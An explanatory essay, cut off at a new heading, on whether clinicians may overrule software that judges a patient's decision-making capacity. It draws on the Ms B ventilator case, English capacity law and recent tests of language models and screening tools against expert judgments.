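# When Clinicians May Override an Algorithm's Assessment of a Patient's Decision-Making Capacity

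## What a finding of capacity is and what follows from it

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. In medicine, it determines who decides about treatment. A patient who has capacity may refuse any treatment, including life-sustaining treatment such as ventilation, dialysis or tube feeding. If a patient lacks capacity, someone else makes the decision for her or with her. Doctors judge capacity constantly, usually without saying so, and occasionally a court has to decide.

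Software may soon play a part in that judgment. Four American psychiatrists, MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity assessments*, saw promise in algorithms that screen patients for incapacity, but thought medicine was far from ready to use them safely. They left open whether a doctor who disagrees with an algorithm's assessment of a patient may overrule it. They wrote that giving the doctor the last word is tempting, but could harm patients if the algorithm is consistently more accurate than doctors are. They considered guidelines on when and how a physician may overrule an algorithm essential, but did not propose any.

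A capacity algorithm is any software that returns a judgment of whether, or how probably, a patient has capacity. Its output is that judgment, which may be a score, a category or a recommendation. The finding is the conclusion about capacity that someone records and acts on. A clinician overrides the algorithm by making a finding contrary to its output. An English case that involved no algorithm shows how much can depend on a finding.

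### Ms B's case

The patient in the England and Wales High Court case *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) was a social worker in her forties who headed a department. In February 2001 a malformation of the blood vessels in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down, and she soon depended entirely on a ventilator. She had signed a living will in 1999, after a first and milder bleed, asking doctors to withdraw treatment if she could no longer give instructions and had a life-threatening condition, permanent mental impairment or permanent unconsciousness. Her doctors told her that it was not specific enough to authorise stopping the ventilator. After surgery in March, she regained some head movement and the ability to speak. She then asked for the ventilator to be switched off.

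On 10 April a consultant psychiatrist, Dr L (the judge withheld most names), concluded that Ms B had capacity. A second, Dr E, agreed on 11 April. Staff began preparing to stop the ventilator, and agreed with Ms B that she would have three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. On 12 April Dr E amended her report to state that Ms B did not have capacity, Dr L changed his to match, and the hospital called off the preparations. Both psychiatrists saw her again that summer but reached no firm conclusion. On 8 August an independent psychiatrist found that she was not depressed and was competent to have the ventilation stopped.

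From then on the hospital treated her as having capacity, but it kept the ventilator running. Her doctors could not bring themselves to turn it off; one felt she was being asked to kill Ms B. They offered instead to gradually reduce the ventilator's breaths over about three weeks, without restoring them if she could not cope. Ms B refused. She had less than a 1% chance of ever breathing unaided, so the programme would have meant a slower death, and the judge later described it as "designed to help the treating clinicians and the other carers".

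Ms B began proceedings in January 2002. *Woman makes legal history in right to die case* (Dyer, 2002) reported that no patient in the United Kingdom had gone to court for this before, and that the judge heard part of the case at her bedside. The hospital trust again disputed her capacity. Its barrister pointed to the effect of a year in intensive care, possible psychological regression, signs of ambivalence, and the fact that she had never tried a spinal rehabilitation unit. The expert evidence did not support him. Dr Sensky, a psychiatrist whom the Official Solicitor had instructed to help the court, examined her twice and put her at the extreme end of competence. Another psychiatrist, Dr I, looked throughout for reasons to think her incompetent but eventually accepted that none applied. A spinal surgeon, Mr G, agreed that she was mentally competent but thought she could not give informed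 consent until she had experienced rehabilitation, which might take two years.

The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected Mr G's argument. Patients often have to choose without having experienced the alternatives, and on his reasoning no patient in Ms B's position could even refuse rehabilitation. The judge held that Ms B had had capacity since 8 August and that the trust had treated her unlawfully since then. The damages for that trespass were £100, according to The Independent's *Miss B*. The Herald's *Miss B dies peacefully after ventilator is switched off* reported that she died in her sleep that April, after doctors took her off the ventilator. Her lawyers had chosen not to contest Dr E and Dr L's finding of incapacity in April 2001, so the court never ruled on whether it was right.

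Butler-Sloss added guidance for hospitals that might face a similar request. They should presume that the patient has capacity. If nobody doubts it, doctors must respect an informed refusal, whatever they think is best for the patient. If somebody does doubt it, doctors should resolve the doubt as soon as possible, in the ordinary way and inside the hospital where they can. In the meantime, they should care for the patient according to their judgment of her best interests. They must not confuse the question of capacity with the nature of her decision, however grave, or let their own distress distort their assessment of her capacity.

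The rest of the guidance deals with what had gone wrong after August. Where disagreement about capacity persists, the patient should take part in resolving it and, if possible, in choosing an outside expert. Managers must not let a case drag on unresolved. Doctors who accept that a patient has capacity but cannot bring themselves to carry out her wishes have a duty to find others who will. If outside medical help does not resolve the matter, the hospital should go to the High Court or seek the Official Solicitor's advice. A severely disabled patient with capacity has the same right to decide as anyone else.

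### The four abilities

Most American hospitals use the test from *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (Appelbaum and Grisso, 1988), which drew four abilities from the legal standards of the time: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) provides questions that clinicians can use to assess each ability. English law uses a similar but not identical list, in section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*.

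| Ability | What the patient has to do | Example of a question | Nearest part of section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the basic meaning of what the doctor has told her | Can you tell me in your own words what the treatment is for? | Understand the relevant information; retain it |
| Appreciation | Accept that the information applies to her | What do you think will happen to you without treatment? | No separate part |
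| Reasoning | Compare the options and give reasons for her choice | Why is this option better than that one? | Use or weigh the information |
| Expressing a choice | Indicate a preference clearly | Have you decided, and what is your decision? | Communicate the decision by any means |

A patient can understand information about a treatment without appreciating how it applies to him. In *Capacity, Informed Consent, and Third-Party Decision-Making*, Appel (2024) imagines a patient who agrees that antibiotics cure bacterial pneumonia but thinks he does not need them because a magical forcefield protects him. An English assessor would presumably have to consider this under the patient's ability to use or weigh information.

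Appelbaum describes a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. She has grown confused over the past year and seems depressed, but neither fact determines whether she has capacity. She has capacity if she can state her choice, understand her condition, appreciate that she will probably die without the operation, and weigh the options. Appelbaum would ask for a relatively high level of performance because her life is at stake, a practice known as the sliding scale.

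### The statutory test and the presumption

Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if she cannot make the decision in question for herself because her mind or brain is impaired or not working as it should. The impairment may be permanent or temporary. A finding of incapacity therefore requires showing both that she fails at least one part of section 3 and that an impairment explains the failure. The courts applied a very similar test in 2002, before the Act. Dr I and Dr Sensky found no depressive illness in Ms B and no other abnormality that pointed to mental illness, so the trust's argument would be hard to make today as well.

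Section 1 of the Act requires everyone to assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, so the burden of proof is on whoever alleges incapacity. Nobody may treat her as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help her have failed. Such help can include plain language, pictures, an interpreter or a speaking valve like the one Ms B used. In legal proceedings the standard is the balance of probabilities, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the patient keeps the right to decide. The same would be true if the only evidence were an algorithm's output of a fifty per cent chance of incapacity.

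The test and the presumption of capacity both apply to a particular decision at a particular time. As the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper explains in *Mental Capacity Assessments In Practice* (2026), a person may be able to decide about her health but not her finances. Capacity can also change over time. Fatigue, drugs or bad news just before the interview can reduce it, so Appelbaum advises evaluating a patient at two different times, where possible, before concluding that the patient cannot decide. How long a finding remains reliable is a matter of judgment. Appel knows of no fixed interval and would reassess sooner when the stakes are higher. An algorithm's output from 11 April 2001 would have been of little use to Ms B's doctors in August.

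A patient's refusal can remain valid after the patient loses capacity. In Appel's example, a patient with capacity declines emergency dialysis. The kidney specialist is not allowed to wait until waste products build up in the blood and confuse the patient, and then treat on the ground that the patient no longer has capacity.

Section 1 also bars anyone from treating a person as incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Without that rule the right to refuse would belong only to patients who agreed with their doctors. The rule still lets a doctor take a startling choice as a reason to look harder. What it forbids is inferring incapacity from the choice alone, and Dr Sensky thought that Ms B's clinicians had come close to this: they started from her decision, which they could not endorse, when they should have started from her ability to make one. She valued life on a ventilator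 as worse than death. They did not, and a difference in values is no defect of capacity. (Some accounts do count the possession of values as a fifth element of capacity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*.)

In practice, it is difficult to judge a patient's ability to choose separately from the choice itself. English judges had long held that a patient with capacity may refuse treatment for irrational reasons or for none. Yet Butler-Sloss questioned Ms B's reasons closely before finding her competent, and Stauch, in *Comment on Re B*, thought this seemed to contradict the earlier cases. Assessors probably have to ask about reasons, since they can hardly observe how a patient weighs information except through the reasons the patient gives. But people can know what they want without being able to explain it, and Appel reports the criticism that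 the reasons people give when asked seldom match how they decided. Any assessment based on the patient's words has this weakness, including one made by software.

### Capacity and legal competence

Legal competence is a person's standing in law to make decisions, and only a court or tribunal can remove it. Appel recounts that until the 1970s, American courts generally declared a person incompetent for all purposes. A guardian often then made every choice for her, and she could regain her standing only through the courts. A clinician's finding of incapacity covers one decision, and a clinician can reverse it the next day.

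The use of "capacity" and "competence" is unsettled. Appelbaum uses them interchangeably, as did the judge in Ms B's case. There is also some disagreement about how far a clinician's authority goes. In 1988 Appelbaum and Grisso limited the examiner to gathering information and deciding whether a court needed to rule on competence. By 2007 Appelbaum was defending the ordinary practice of doctors deciding capacity themselves, because sending every doubtful case to a judge would probably bring medicine and the courts to a halt. The clinician's finding therefore normally takes effect without a court's involvement, and an algorithm's output would enter when the clinician makes that finding.

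### From doubt to act

Between the first suspicion that a patient cannot decide and the moment when someone touches the ventilator there are six steps.

1. Doubt. Because of the presumption, nobody assesses a patient formally until something raises a question, and often nothing does. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 acutely ill medical inpatients in which as many as 48% could not consent to treatment. Their clinical teams had noticed about a quarter of those.
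2. Assessment. A clinician makes sure that the patient has the relevant information and then tests the four abilities. Any doctor who knows the criteria should be able to do this, though a psychiatrist may help in complex cases. A capacity algorithm could contribute here, or earlier, as the screen that MacIntyre and colleagues have in mind.
3. Finding. Someone concludes that the patient has capacity or lacks it. If she seems to lack it and there is time, the clinician first treats whatever may be clouding her mind, such as fever, low oxygen or sedation, and tries again.
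4. Who decides. If she has capacity, she does. If not, the answer may lie in an advance directive, which is an instruction or a choice of decision-maker that she made beforehand, or with a surrogate, the person who decides for her. In an emergency the clinician may act, and a court can settle disputes that nobody else can.
5. The treatment decision: to start, continue, refuse or stop.
6. The act. Someone carries the decision out.

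The fourth step varies most from place to place. Many American states rank the relatives whom doctors should approach, usually the spouse first, then adult children, parents and siblings. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives relatives no automatic power to decide. A patient can appoint an attorney in advance, and a court can appoint a deputy. Otherwise the person who provides the treatment must act in the patient's best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes and consulting those close to her. If the decision concerns life-sustaining treatment, whoever judges those interests must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death.

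In April 2001 the problem in Ms B's case was the finding about her capacity. After August, everyone treating her accepted that the decision was hers. She had made it, but for months nobody would carry it out or find someone who would. A better finding, from a person or a machine, would not have helped her then.

A finding also does not settle whether treatment will continue. Butler-Sloss stressed that her ruling left Ms B free to change her mind. If a patient is found to lack capacity, a surrogate or a court may still conclude that the patient would have wanted treatment stopped. The finding changes whose judgment counts, which in a case like Ms B's can determine whether the patient lives.

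### Three questions for an algorithm

Someone at Ms B's bedside could ask a computer whether she can decide, what she would want, or whether she will recover, but only the first question is about capacity.

The second question is one for a preference predictor, a model that estimates which treatment a patient would choose if she could. It belongs after a finding of incapacity, especially when no surrogate is available. MacIntyre and colleagues discuss this use alongside capacity assessment. They imagine an algorithm that uses a patient's posts, texts and emails to infer her wishes, though they think such an algorithm is highly unlikely soon. The third question is one for prognostic models. Such a model might produce a prognosis like Ms B's, which was a less than 1% chance of breathing unaided. That prognosis was information for her to understand and weigh, and it had no bearing on whether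 she was able to do so.

The questions are easy to confuse, and Mr G nearly did so. He had published research on paralysed patients who asked to die soon after their injury and were later grateful that nobody had acted on their requests. That research is evidence about what a patient may come to want, but he used it to argue that Ms B could not yet give informed consent. The judge would not accept it as a basis for the legal concept of capacity. A developer could unintentionally repeat the mistake in software. A model trained on the records of such patients might predict quite accurately that Ms B would change her mind. If a hospital treated that prediction as a sign of incapacity, it would take away her right to decide because of what other patients later felt.

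### Two versions of Ms B's case

Suppose that Ms B's hospital had used a capacity algorithm and that the Mental Capacity Act had been in force. Everything else about the case is the same, including her paralysis, prognosis and request. A clinician examines her and disagrees with the algorithm's output.

In version 1, the algorithm classifies Ms B as lacking capacity, and the clinician finds that she has it. If the clinician's finding stands, the decision is Ms B's, and she dies within hours of a doctor switching off the ventilator. If the finding of capacity is false, she has died because of a choice she was not able to make. If the clinician is right but defers to the algorithm, Ms B stays on the ventilator against her will.

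In version 2, the algorithm's output is that the patient has capacity, but the clinician finds that she lacks it, as Dr E did on 12 April. The override takes the decision away from her, and ventilation continues while others decide what is in her best interests. If the clinician's finding of incapacity is false, the hospital is keeping a capable woman alive on a machine that she has refused. If the clinician is right but defers to the algorithm, the patient dies because of a request that should not have counted as her decision.

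## What algorithms can say about a patient's capacity, and how well

In either version of Ms B's case, a clinician who disagrees with the algorithm would want to know how often outputs like this one are right. Researchers have only begun to study this. No algorithm appears to be in routine use for making capacity findings, although a hospital could be using one without publishing anything about it. Two teams published tests of such software in the summer of 2026, and both wrote that it was not ready for clinical use.

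### Kinds of tool

A screening tool searches medical records for patients who may lack capacity. It produces a risk score or a flag, which prompts a clinician to take a closer look.

Other software could score an interview, which clinicians already do by hand. The review *Assessment of decisional capacity* counted 23 instruments for assessing capacity to consent to treatment, most built on the four abilities. One of these, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, gives up to 6 points for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. It has no pass mark (Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues, 2024, *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent*), so the clinician still has to decide whether the patient has capacity, and somebody would have to do so even if a program awarded the points from a transcript.

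A program can also recommend a category, such as "has capacity" or "lacks capacity". A clinician can disagree with any of these outputs, but only a recommended category looks like a finding.

MacIntyre and colleagues mostly had screening in mind. They suggested that software could sort patients into high, medium and low risk of lacking capacity, so that doctors could confirm the clear cases with little effort. It could also read requests for a psychiatrist's assessment in advance and warn the psychiatrist if assessments in similar cases had almost never changed a patient's care. They wanted fewer assessments because being assessed can itself harm a patient. Two of them, Mirza and Appel, had argued in *Capacity reconceptualized from assessment tool to clinical intervention* that doctors should weigh the benefits and drawbacks before challenging anyone's capacity. Up to a quarter of psychiatric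 consultations in hospitals are to assess capacity.

MacIntyre and colleagues' other proposals concern the assessment itself. Software might identify why a patient is struggling and suggest questions to ask. For example, if the likely problem is that nobody has explained the treatment properly, the assessor could check that first, and the software could supply simpler material for the patient. The software might also alert doctors to their own biases. MacIntyre and colleagues expect algorithms to apply the sliding scale more accurately than people do, though they cite no test of this.

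Most of these uses leave the finding to a clinician who has examined the patient carefully. The exception is the quick confirmation of clear cases, where the clinician has been told to check only briefly and so may miss the algorithm's mistakes.

### The Turkish guardianship cases

The most direct test so far used language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026) gave three models 234 real cases from one Turkish hospital. In each case, a civil court had referred an adult between 2018 and 2024 for advice on whether they needed a guardian, and a board of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a specialist in forensic medicine had made a recommendation. The researchers scored the models against the board's recommendations.

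Two forensic specialists turned each file into an anonymous summary of the person's diagnoses, medication, examination findings and test scores. They left out the board's conclusion and any wording that might reveal it. Each model received the summary and the text of four articles of the Turkish Civil Code, and had to choose one of those articles or "no guardianship". The researchers ran this test around the end of 2025 and repeated it about a month later.

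| Board's recommendation | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 agreed | Gemini 3 Pro agreed | Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 405: guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency | 154 | 97.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Article 406: guardianship because of addiction, overspending or similar | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Article 408: guardianship at the person's own request | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
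| Article 429: a legal adviser | 18 | 16.7% | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| No guardian needed | 34 | 91.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| All cases | 234 | 82.5% | 86.3% | 79.5% |
| Kappa against the board | | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Kappa against the model's own earlier answers | | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

(The paper also gives a lower range for Article 405, 88% to 94%, but only the figures in the table add up to the overall accuracies.)

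Gemini's 86.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because the board recommended Article 405 so often that a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65.8%. Kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often the model and the board give each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and always answering "Article 405" gives 0. The models' kappas of 0.60 to 0.73 therefore show that they used information in the files. The differences between the three models were not statistically significant.

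A model might match the board's recommendations fairly often by using the diagnosis and little else. The board recommended Article 405 for 102 of the 112 people with dementia and for 23 of the 24 with moderate or severe intellectual disability. It recommended a legal adviser for 9 of the 12 with mild intellectual disability, and no guardianship for 24 of the 39 with no documented diagnosis. A rule that gave each of these groups its most common recommendation, and recommended Article 405 for everybody else, would have matched the board in roughly 78% of cases, compared with 79.5% for Claude. The rule has an advantage because it was derived from the same cases. Relying so heavily on diagnosis would be a serious fault in a capacity assessment, because people with the same diagnosis often differ in what they can decide.

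All three models did badly on Article 408, which allows an adult who cannot manage her affairs because of old age, disability, inexperience or serious illness to ask for a guardian. Whether she asked is decisive, but the summaries left this out because the court files did not record it consistently. Without that information, the models usually chose Article 405. Aydogan and colleagues think the omission explains only part of the failure, and suspect that the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to people's remaining abilities. Their data cannot separate the two explanations, but repeating the test with the request included could. In practice, the error would cause a person to lose control of her affairs under a measure she had not asked for.

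The models' errors were hard to detect from their explanations. Forensic specialists read all 702 explanations and flagged 4 for recommending Article 405 without clear justification or without properly considering a less restrictive measure. The models' outputs had differed from the board's decisions 121 times. A clinician can therefore learn little from a sensible explanation about whether the output is correct.

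The high retest kappas are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that a model given the same words a month later usually gives the same answer, including when the answer is wrong. Aydogan and colleagues did not test whether rewording a summary would change the output. Stability under rewording is probably more important, because two doctors would rarely describe a patient in identical words.

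In a smaller exercise, two forensic specialists reviewed 60 of the cases, first alone and later with a model's recommendation. They revised their initial answers in 13.3% of reviews when working alone and 6.7% when they had the recommendation. Aydogan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the recommendation made decisions more consistent. The drop could also reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The number of revisions isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and two participants are too few to give either much support.

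Finally, the five categories are about guardianship, which affects a person's legal competence. The models were not asked whether a person could make a particular treatment decision, such as refusing an operation, and the courts, not the board, made the final decision on guardianship. Among the 68 cases with complete data, each extra point on a 100-point scale of daily activities reduced the odds of an Article 405 recommendation by about 4%. Ms B, who was paralysed, would have scored close to zero, which would have raised her odds of that recommendation, yet she was able to decide about her ventilator.

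### Screening older emergency patients

*Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening tool built from the records of 51,195 people aged 65 or over who came to the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The records contained no standard assessment of capacity, so three clinicians judged it by reading 2,000 of the charts. They agreed unanimously that 373 patients had capacity and that 335 lacked it. They classed the other 1,292 (64.6%) as uncertain because the chart contained too little information or the clinicians disagreed.

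The model starts from several crude rules, which draw on the patient's vital signs, the urgency the triage staff assigned, arrival by ambulance, and ChatGPT's classification of the main complaint. Each rule classifies the patient as having capacity or lacking it, or gives no result. A statistical procedure called expectation–maximisation then estimates how reliable each rule is. It starts with a rough estimate, uses it to calculate each patient's probability of incapacity, uses those probabilities to improve the estimate, and repeats until the numbers settle. This procedure doesn't use the clinicians' judgments. Some of those judgments were used to choose a threshold for flagging patients, and the rest were kept for the test.

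On 284 patients held back for the test, the area under the curve was 0.855. This means the model gives a random patient whom the clinicians judged incapable a higher risk than a random patient whom they judged capable about 86% of the time. A hospital also needs a threshold for flagging patients. Sandlin and colleagues set theirs to flag at most 15% of all patients, because they wanted to avoid casting doubt on people who could decide for themselves. At that threshold, the tool flagged 44 test patients, including 37 of the 134 whom the clinicians had judged incapable, and missed the other 97.

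A flag from this tool is therefore fairly informative, but the absence of one is not. Clinicians had judged 40% of the 240 unflagged patients incapable. The tool caught 28% of the incapable patients, which is close to the quarter or so whom clinical teams noticed in the study that Appelbaum cites, though the comparison is loose because the populations differ. A screen like this would help only if it caught patients whom the staff had missed, and nobody has tested that.

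I think… the larger difficulty is with the labels.

The clinicians who judged the charts looked at vital signs, urgency and the main complaint, which the model's rules also use. The category of the main complaint matched the clinicians' judgment in 705 of the 708 charts on which they agreed. The test may therefore have measured little more than whether the model could identify patients who had arrived with a complaint such as confusion. It also excluded the 1,292 uncertain patients, the ones a doctor would most want help with. Sandlin and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, call what they measured "decisional vulnerability" rather than capacity, and describe the work as a proof of concept.

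### Written cases and filmed interviews

Two other tests are less direct. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) wrote 44 imaginary cases about patient autonomy, each with a yes-or-no question. Six concerned capacity to consent and seven refusal of treatment. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attacks refuses all help from an ambulance crew. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital. The reference standard was the majority answer of five physicians.

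At first the three models, which were older than those in the Turkish study, did little better than chance. They matched the physicians' answers in 22, 26 and 27 of the 44 cases, with kappas of 0, 0.14 and 0.32. The researchers then revised their instructions and questions until they could not reduce the disagreements further, and the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. But they measured the improvement on the same 44 cases, so nobody knows how well the revised instructions would work on new cases. Some of the revisions also hinted strongly at the answer. In one case, the original question was whether a surgeon could operate on a nine-year-old whose teacher had brought her in, and the revised question was whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority".

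The models agreed with one another (kappa 0.73) much better than with the physicians before the revisions. A hospital that used a second language model to check the first could easily get the same mistake from both.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise psychiatric symptoms in an interview. It is the nearest thing to a test of interview scoring, though it did not assess capacity. A trained actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia in three filmed interviews. Ten models read the transcripts, and 108 clinicians, mostly early in their careers, watched the films. Both groups rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Three senior psychiatrists had agreed on the reference ratings after about three hours' work on each film.

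The two best models matched the reference on 72% of ratings, and the average clinician matched it on 68%. Individual clinicians ranged from 36% to 89%. The 72% is probably a little high, as the researchers acknowledge, because they tried many models and settings and then reported the best.

Clinicians and GPT-5.1, the model that Lenz and colleagues examined most closely, made different kinds of errors. Clinicians tended to decide that a symptom was present or absent when the interview did not show either. GPT-5.1 more often answered that it could not assess a symptom, partly because it had only the words of the interview. Assessing nine of the symptoms, such as restlessness and blunted emotion, depends on watching the patient, and GPT-5.1 got none of the nine right in the schizophrenia interview.

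Because the errors differed, Lenz and colleagues also simulated using the model to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. Choosing between the two clinicians at random gave the reference answer in 41% to 46% of the disputed ratings, depending on the interview. The model's answer matched the reference in 52% to 71%, and a board-certified clinician's answer did so in 59% to 68%. This is some evidence that a model could be useful as a second opinion on symptoms, though it comes from three performances by one actor.

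### How far human assessors agree

These scores are hard to interpret unless we know how well people judge capacity. Researchers often test this by filming capacity interviews and asking several doctors to judge the same films, as Marson (1997) did in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimers-Disease*. The results vary widely. In one study, five experienced psychiatrists judged 555 filmed interviews with 188 people with Alzheimer's disease, who were considering whether to appoint someone to make decisions about research for them and whether to join two imaginary trials. Kappas ranged from 0.17 to 0.64 between pairs of psychiatrists, and from 0.40 to 0.45 for the group as a whole.

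Other clinicians have agreed much better, with an average kappa of 0.76 when several assessed the same 40 patients. The patients they disagreed about had cognitive test results between those of the patients everyone thought capable and those everyone thought incapable. This may explain part of the variation between studies. Assessors will agree most of the time if most of the patients are clearly capable or clearly incapable, but they will disagree more in a study that recruits people with mild dementia.

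Di Fazio and colleagues found some of the lowest agreement. Five specialists separately interviewed the same 34 outpatients with schizophrenia and rated the four abilities from 0 to 100. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.65, for a psychiatrist and a geriatrician rating reasoning, down to −0.01, for a forensic psychiatrist and a medico-legal doctor rating the ability to express a choice. But each specialist acted out a situation from his or her own field. Capacity depends on the decision, so a patient might have reasoned better about an anaesthetic than about a psychiatric drug. The study therefore probably overstates how much the doctors would have disagreed about a single decision.

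Structured interviews seem to help. In the same study, scores on two of them correlated at between 0.57 and 0.92, depending on the ability assessed. But many clinicians have little training in any structured method. In *Assessing decision-making capacity in clinical practice in Norway*, Jorem, Førde and colleagues interviewed 44 psychiatrists, psychologists, general practitioners and lawyers after Norway made incapacity a condition of involuntary psychiatric care in 2017. They described assessments of uneven quality, particularly in primary care, and a lack of training in the four abilities.

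The Turkish models' kappas of 0.60 to 0.73 fall within this human range, but that doesn't show the models are as good as doctors, because kappas from different patients and different categories are not comparable. The useful comparison would be with a second board that read the same 234 summaries, but Aydogan and colleagues did not have one. Gemini's 0.73 would be about as good as anyone could expect if two boards agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, but poor if they agreed at 0.95.

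### What "accurate" can mean

MacIntyre and colleagues mention software that outperformed radiologists at finding breast cancer, which a biopsy can confirm or rule out. No later test can show whether a patient was able to decide about dialysis on a particular afternoon, so researchers have to use somebody's judgment as the reference standard. MacIntyre and colleagues, citing a 2005 study of psychiatric inpatients by Cairns and colleagues, accept that without a gold standard nobody can establish that any single assessment is valid.

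This makes an accuracy figure hard to interpret, even assuming there is always a right answer. Suppose that an expert panel is right about capacity in 90% of cases, that an algorithm is also right in 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%). Measured against the panel, the algorithm will be 82% accurate, although it is as good as the panel. A perfect algorithm would score 90%, and one that made exactly the same mistakes as the panel would score 100%.

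Developers who train an algorithm on a panel's judgments are training it to imitate the panel. They can show that it comes closer to the panel than an ordinary doctor does, which is roughly what Lenz and colleagues showed for symptoms, but they cannot show by this method that it is better than the panel. The same limit applies to the algorithm that worried MacIntyre and colleagues, one so reliable that overruling it would harm patients. It would be reliable in the sense that it accurately predicted what certain experts would conclude.

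Structured scores do not avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the pass mark. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer’s Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers tested 37 people with Alzheimer's disease on their ability to consent to research. When they took the pass marks from the scores of healthy people, 31 of the 37 failed on at least one ability. When they took them from experts' judgments, 23 failed. Eight people's results depended on the choice of pass mark, and their answers in the interview were the same either way. (Some writers go further and hold that capacity is partly a value judgment, in which case there may not always be a single right answer to find.)

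Researchers could improve these tests by recording each expert's judgment before the panel confers, using more than one panel, and reporting how an algorithm performs on patients the experts disagree about. For some of those patients, the most accurate output would be that experts would disagree. The tests so far mostly ruled out that answer. Aydogan and colleagues required a single category, Mugu and colleagues required a yes or no, and Sandlin and colleagues removed the uncertain patients before scoring.

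### Who gets assessed

A capacity assessment begins when a doctor doubts a patient's capacity, and doctors may not doubt all patients equally. *Racial Disparities in Psychiatric Decisional Capacity Consultations* (Garrett et al., 2022) reviewed 181 requests for a psychiatrist to assess capacity at one hospital in 2018 and 2019, and compared the racial makeup of those patients with that of everyone admitted. Psychiatric News (2022) reported that medical teams were more likely to request an assessment for Black and Hispanic patients than for White and Asian patients. The researchers concluded that bias seems to enter "from the beginning of the process".

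These data come from one hospital, and a comparison with all admissions cannot show how many of the requests were unjustified. MacIntyre and colleagues suggest one way the disparity could arise. Doctors tend to overestimate how well patients understand medical information, and they do so most with Black patients. A doctor who explains too little may then mistake the patient's confusion for incapacity.

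An algorithm could learn the same pattern. If developers train it on requests for assessment, it will learn whom doctors tend to doubt. If they train it on the results of assessments, it will learn only from patients whom somebody already doubted. In both cases it could look accurate when tested on records from the same hospital. Removing race from the data may not solve this. MacIntyre and colleagues cite research in which models could predict patients' self-reported race from degraded medical images when experts often could not.

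The existing tests cannot rule out such a bias. Aydogan and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between older and younger people, but did not report results by ethnicity. In the Boston records, only 21 of the 708 patients with agreed labels were Hispanic, too few to show whether the screen works as well for them as for others.

An algorithm that screens every patient could find incapable patients whom nobody had thought to assess, because it would not depend on a doctor first having doubts. But it would still depend on what staff had written down. If nurses are quicker to record "confused" for some patients than for others, the algorithm will flag those patients more often, and clinicians who check the flags against the same charts will tend to agree with them.

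## Whether the law lets a clinician override the algorithm

Nothing in the law of England and Wales, the European Union or the United States seems to make a capacity algorithm's output binding on a clinician. English law even requires an override in some cases, because a doctor who treats a patient without consent must himself believe that she lacks capacity. It is less clear how a hospital may respond to a clinician who disagrees with its software, or how much of a capacity finding the clinician may leave to the software.

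### What counts as an override

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Senate, defines overriding an output as "making a decision contrary to such output". In a capacity assessment, that decision is the clinician's finding on capacity, and it must concern the same patient and treatment decision as the output.

A clinician can override an algorithm's output only if a clinical finding can contradict it. No finding contradicts a 40% probability of incapacity unless the hospital has chosen a threshold above which the algorithm counts a patient as incapable. A flag from the Boston screening tool means that someone should look more closely, so a clinician who does so and finds that the patient has capacity has not overridden anything. The absence of a flag doesn't mean the tool has judged the patient capable either, since it missed most of the incapable patients in its test.

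Overriding is also easy to confuse with several other things a clinician might do. The table uses version 1 of Ms B's case, in which the algorithm classifies her as lacking capacity.

| What the clinician does | Is it an override? |
|---|---|
| Assesses Ms B without running the algorithm | No, because there is no output to contradict |
| Runs the algorithm but ignores the output when making her finding | Only if she happens to find that Ms B has capacity |
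| Asks another psychiatrist to see Ms B before making a finding | Not yet |
| Considers the output, examines Ms B and finds that she has capacity | Yes |
| Finds that Ms B has capacity after the hospital has acted on a finding of incapacity | Yes, and it also reverses the earlier finding |

A hospital that counts its overrides will probably include both cases in which clinicians considered the algorithm's output and disagreed, and cases in which nobody read it. It could separate them by asking clinicians whether they saw the output before making their finding.

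Reversing a finding means acting on the new one as well as recording it. When Dr E changed her mind about Ms B, staff had to stop preparing to turn off the ventilator. If the hospital had instead been acting on a finding of incapacity, it would have had to hand the decision back to Ms B and reconsider any treatment it had started without her consent.

### England and Wales: the belief of the person who acts

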